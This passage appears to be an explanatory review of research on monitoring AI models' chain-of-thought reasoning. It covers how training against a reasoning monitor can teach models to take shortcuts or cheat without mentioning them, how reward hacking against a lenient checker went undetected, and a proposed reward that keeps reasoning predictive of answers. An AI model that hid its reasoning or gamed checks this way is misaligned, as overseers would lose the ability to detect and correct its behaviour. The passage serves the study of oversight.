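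Models often wrote that they were breaking the instruction and then kept breaking it, so misunderstanding doesn't fully explain the failures. Here too, stating a rule didn't make a model follow it, but unlike the office agents, these models apparently couldn't comply.

Low controllability is encouraging for monitoring, because a model that can't keep certain words out of its reasoning when asked would probably also struggle to hide a plan. However, the test measures how well a model follows a user's instruction, and the model might be better or worse at shaping its reasoning text without being asked. The researchers note that the test covers only a few kinds of control.

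Larger open models did somewhat better, though the gain levelled off. Longer reasoning lowered the scores, as did reinforcement learning on mathematics, which reduced one 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model's score by more than a factor of ten.

By November, the evidence was less reassuring. Pachocki and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can increase controllability, as can training on text written by other models. The March result came from one small model trained only on mathematics, so the effect may depend on what the training rewards. For example, training with many detailed instructions might teach a model to follow them in its reasoning too.

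According to 凤凰网科技, the AI Security Institute's tests found that recent models were better than older ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, but still had difficulty doing so over tens of thousands of words. The institute tested only explicit instructions and has no figures on how often models leave content out in ordinary use.

A model's ability to control what it writes in its reasoning also bears on whether that text influences its decisions. If a model leaves out a consideration when asked and still makes the same decision just as often, it didn't need to write that consideration down to make the decision. An easy first test would be to ask models to reason about borderline requests without using words such as "harmful" or "illegal". Researchers would have to check for paraphrases, because a model that writes "someone could get hurt" has raised the same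 concern.

### When training penalises the text

Developers can train a model against a monitor that reads its reasoning, reducing the model's reward when the monitor finds bad behaviour there. According to *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, OpenAI showed in 2025 that this training can produce reasoning containing bad behaviour that the monitor can't detect.

For example, a model might take a shortcut in 20 of 100 runs and discuss it openly each time. After training that penalizes such discussion, it might still take 20 shortcuts but discuss only 5 of them. Someone who only counted mentions would think the problem had shrunk by three-quarters.

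If the model had been unable to take a shortcut without first discussing it, the penalty would have reduced both together. We could therefore conclude from the 15 unmentioned shortcuts that the discussion wasn't essential. It could still have influenced the model before the penalty, because training changes the model's weights as well as its text. The original model might have decided to take a shortcut while writing about it, and the retrained model might have learned to make the same decision without writing.

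The same could happen with refusal. If a developer penalises reasoning that contains excuses for helping with a crime, the model could learn to refuse, or it could learn to help without writing an excuse. Reading its reasoning wouldn't distinguish the two. Checking its final answers would, but only for requests the developer thought to test.

*Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* proposes that training's effect on the reasoning text depends on whether the rewards for the text and for the output conflict. If a task rewards shortcuts while a penalty discourages writing about them, the model scores best by taking shortcuts without mentioning them. If a reward favours written reasoning that also helps the model find the right answer, the text can stay informative. The study used different pairs of rewards to train models on two tasks: inserting a backdoor into code and tracking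 a series of coin flips. Its classification of the rewards predicted how training affected monitorability.

Even if developers don't reward or penalise a model's reasoning directly, training still puts some pressure on it. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* finds that training a model only on its outputs can make its reasoning look safer than its behaviour is. A model that learns to write safe-looking answers may start writing safe-looking reasoning too.

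The study also identifies a second mechanism, which works only if the reasoning influences the answer. Suppose a model writes safe-looking reasoning for half of its answers to a borderline request. It refuses 90% of the time after that reasoning and 50% of the time after other reasoning. The share of its refusals that follow safe-looking reasoning is then

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.5} \approx 64\%$$

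Training that rewards refusal will therefore also make safe-looking reasoning more common, even though the reward never depends on the reasoning. If the model refused equally often after either kind of text, this training would leave the share of safe-looking reasoning at 50%. Ordinary safety training will thus shape the text more when the text has a stronger effect on refusal. The same pressure could apply to deliberative alignment, which often ends with reinforcement learning.

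Safe-looking reasoning is harmless if the model writes it because it has judged the request properly. But the model may instead learn which phrases tend to come before a rewarded answer and write them whether or not they fit the request.

### Rewarding text that predicts the answer

Anwar and colleagues tried to strengthen the link between text and action through training. They reward a model when its reasoning text is informative about its output, using a quantity called conditional mutual information. If $X$ is the prompt, $Z$ the reasoning text and $O$ the output, then

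$$I(O;Z \mid X) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{p(O \mid Z, X)}{p(O \mid X)}\right]$$

This is 0 if the text gives no information about the output beyond what the prompt already gives. To estimate it for one output $o_i$, they sample 16 reasoning texts for the same prompt and compare how likely the output is after its own text, $z_i$, with how likely it is on average across all 16:

$$\hat{I}_i = \log p(o_i \mid z_i, x) \;-\; \log \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=1}^{16} p(o_i \mid z_k, x)$$

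In a simplified example, the output is either refusal or compliance. If eight of the 16 texts always lead to refusal and eight never do, a refusal after one of the first eight scores $\log(1/0.5)$, or about 0.69. If all 16 always lead to refusal, every refusal scores 0. Real outputs are whole answers, so a text could also earn a reward if it predicts the wording of the model's refusal.

The researchers divide the estimate by the length of the output so that the model isn't rewarded for unnecessarily long answers. They then scale and cap the result and add it to the task reward. The method doesn't need labels marking which outputs are harmful or dishonest.

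They tested the new reward in several settings where models could earn rewards by cheating. In one, a checker accepted any negative number as the answer to a hard mathematics problem, and another model read the reasoning for signs of cheating. On a problem about melting snowballs, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained without the new reward reasoned its way to one half but answered −50. The monitoring model judged the response genuine. A model trained with the new reward also reasoned its way to one half, and gave that as its answer. The correct answer was one fifth, so in this example the new reward made the answer follow from the reasoning but didn't make the reasoning correct.

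Anwar and colleagues report that, across their experiments, the method prevented models from learning to mislead the monitor, even when training also rewarded them for passing it. It also reduced cheating. It kept the reasoning as monitorable as did a method that used the true labels to reward texts that led the monitor to the right verdict. It could also restore monitorability that earlier training had damaged when used as a separate stage at the end of training. These results suggest that training doesn't inevitably make reasoning harder to monitor.

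They also prove a limit on how much a monitor can gain from reading the text. If $Y$ is the property it is trying to detect, such as whether the model complied, and $\delta$ is the gain in accuracy over reading only the prompt, then

$$0 \le \delta \le \sqrt{2\,I(Y;Z \mid X)}$$

In the earlier example, 30 of 100 prompts could go either way depending on the reasoning. A monitor given only each prompt's refusal rate would be right 85% of the time, and one that also read the reasoning could reach 100%. This 15-point gain comes entirely from those 30 prompts and is well below the limit of about 64 points. The reasoning can't improve the prediction for a request that a model always refuses, however faithful it is.

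Similarly, the reasoning text could earn a high reward for announcing a decision that the model had made on other grounds. For example, the sentence "I must decline" at the end of the reasoning predicts refusal almost perfectly. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that post-hoc explanations can be informative in this sense. In the résumé experiment, a remark that the candidate was overqualified helped predict rejection. Training with this reward could make such remarks more reliable predictors without making the model mention the candidate's name.
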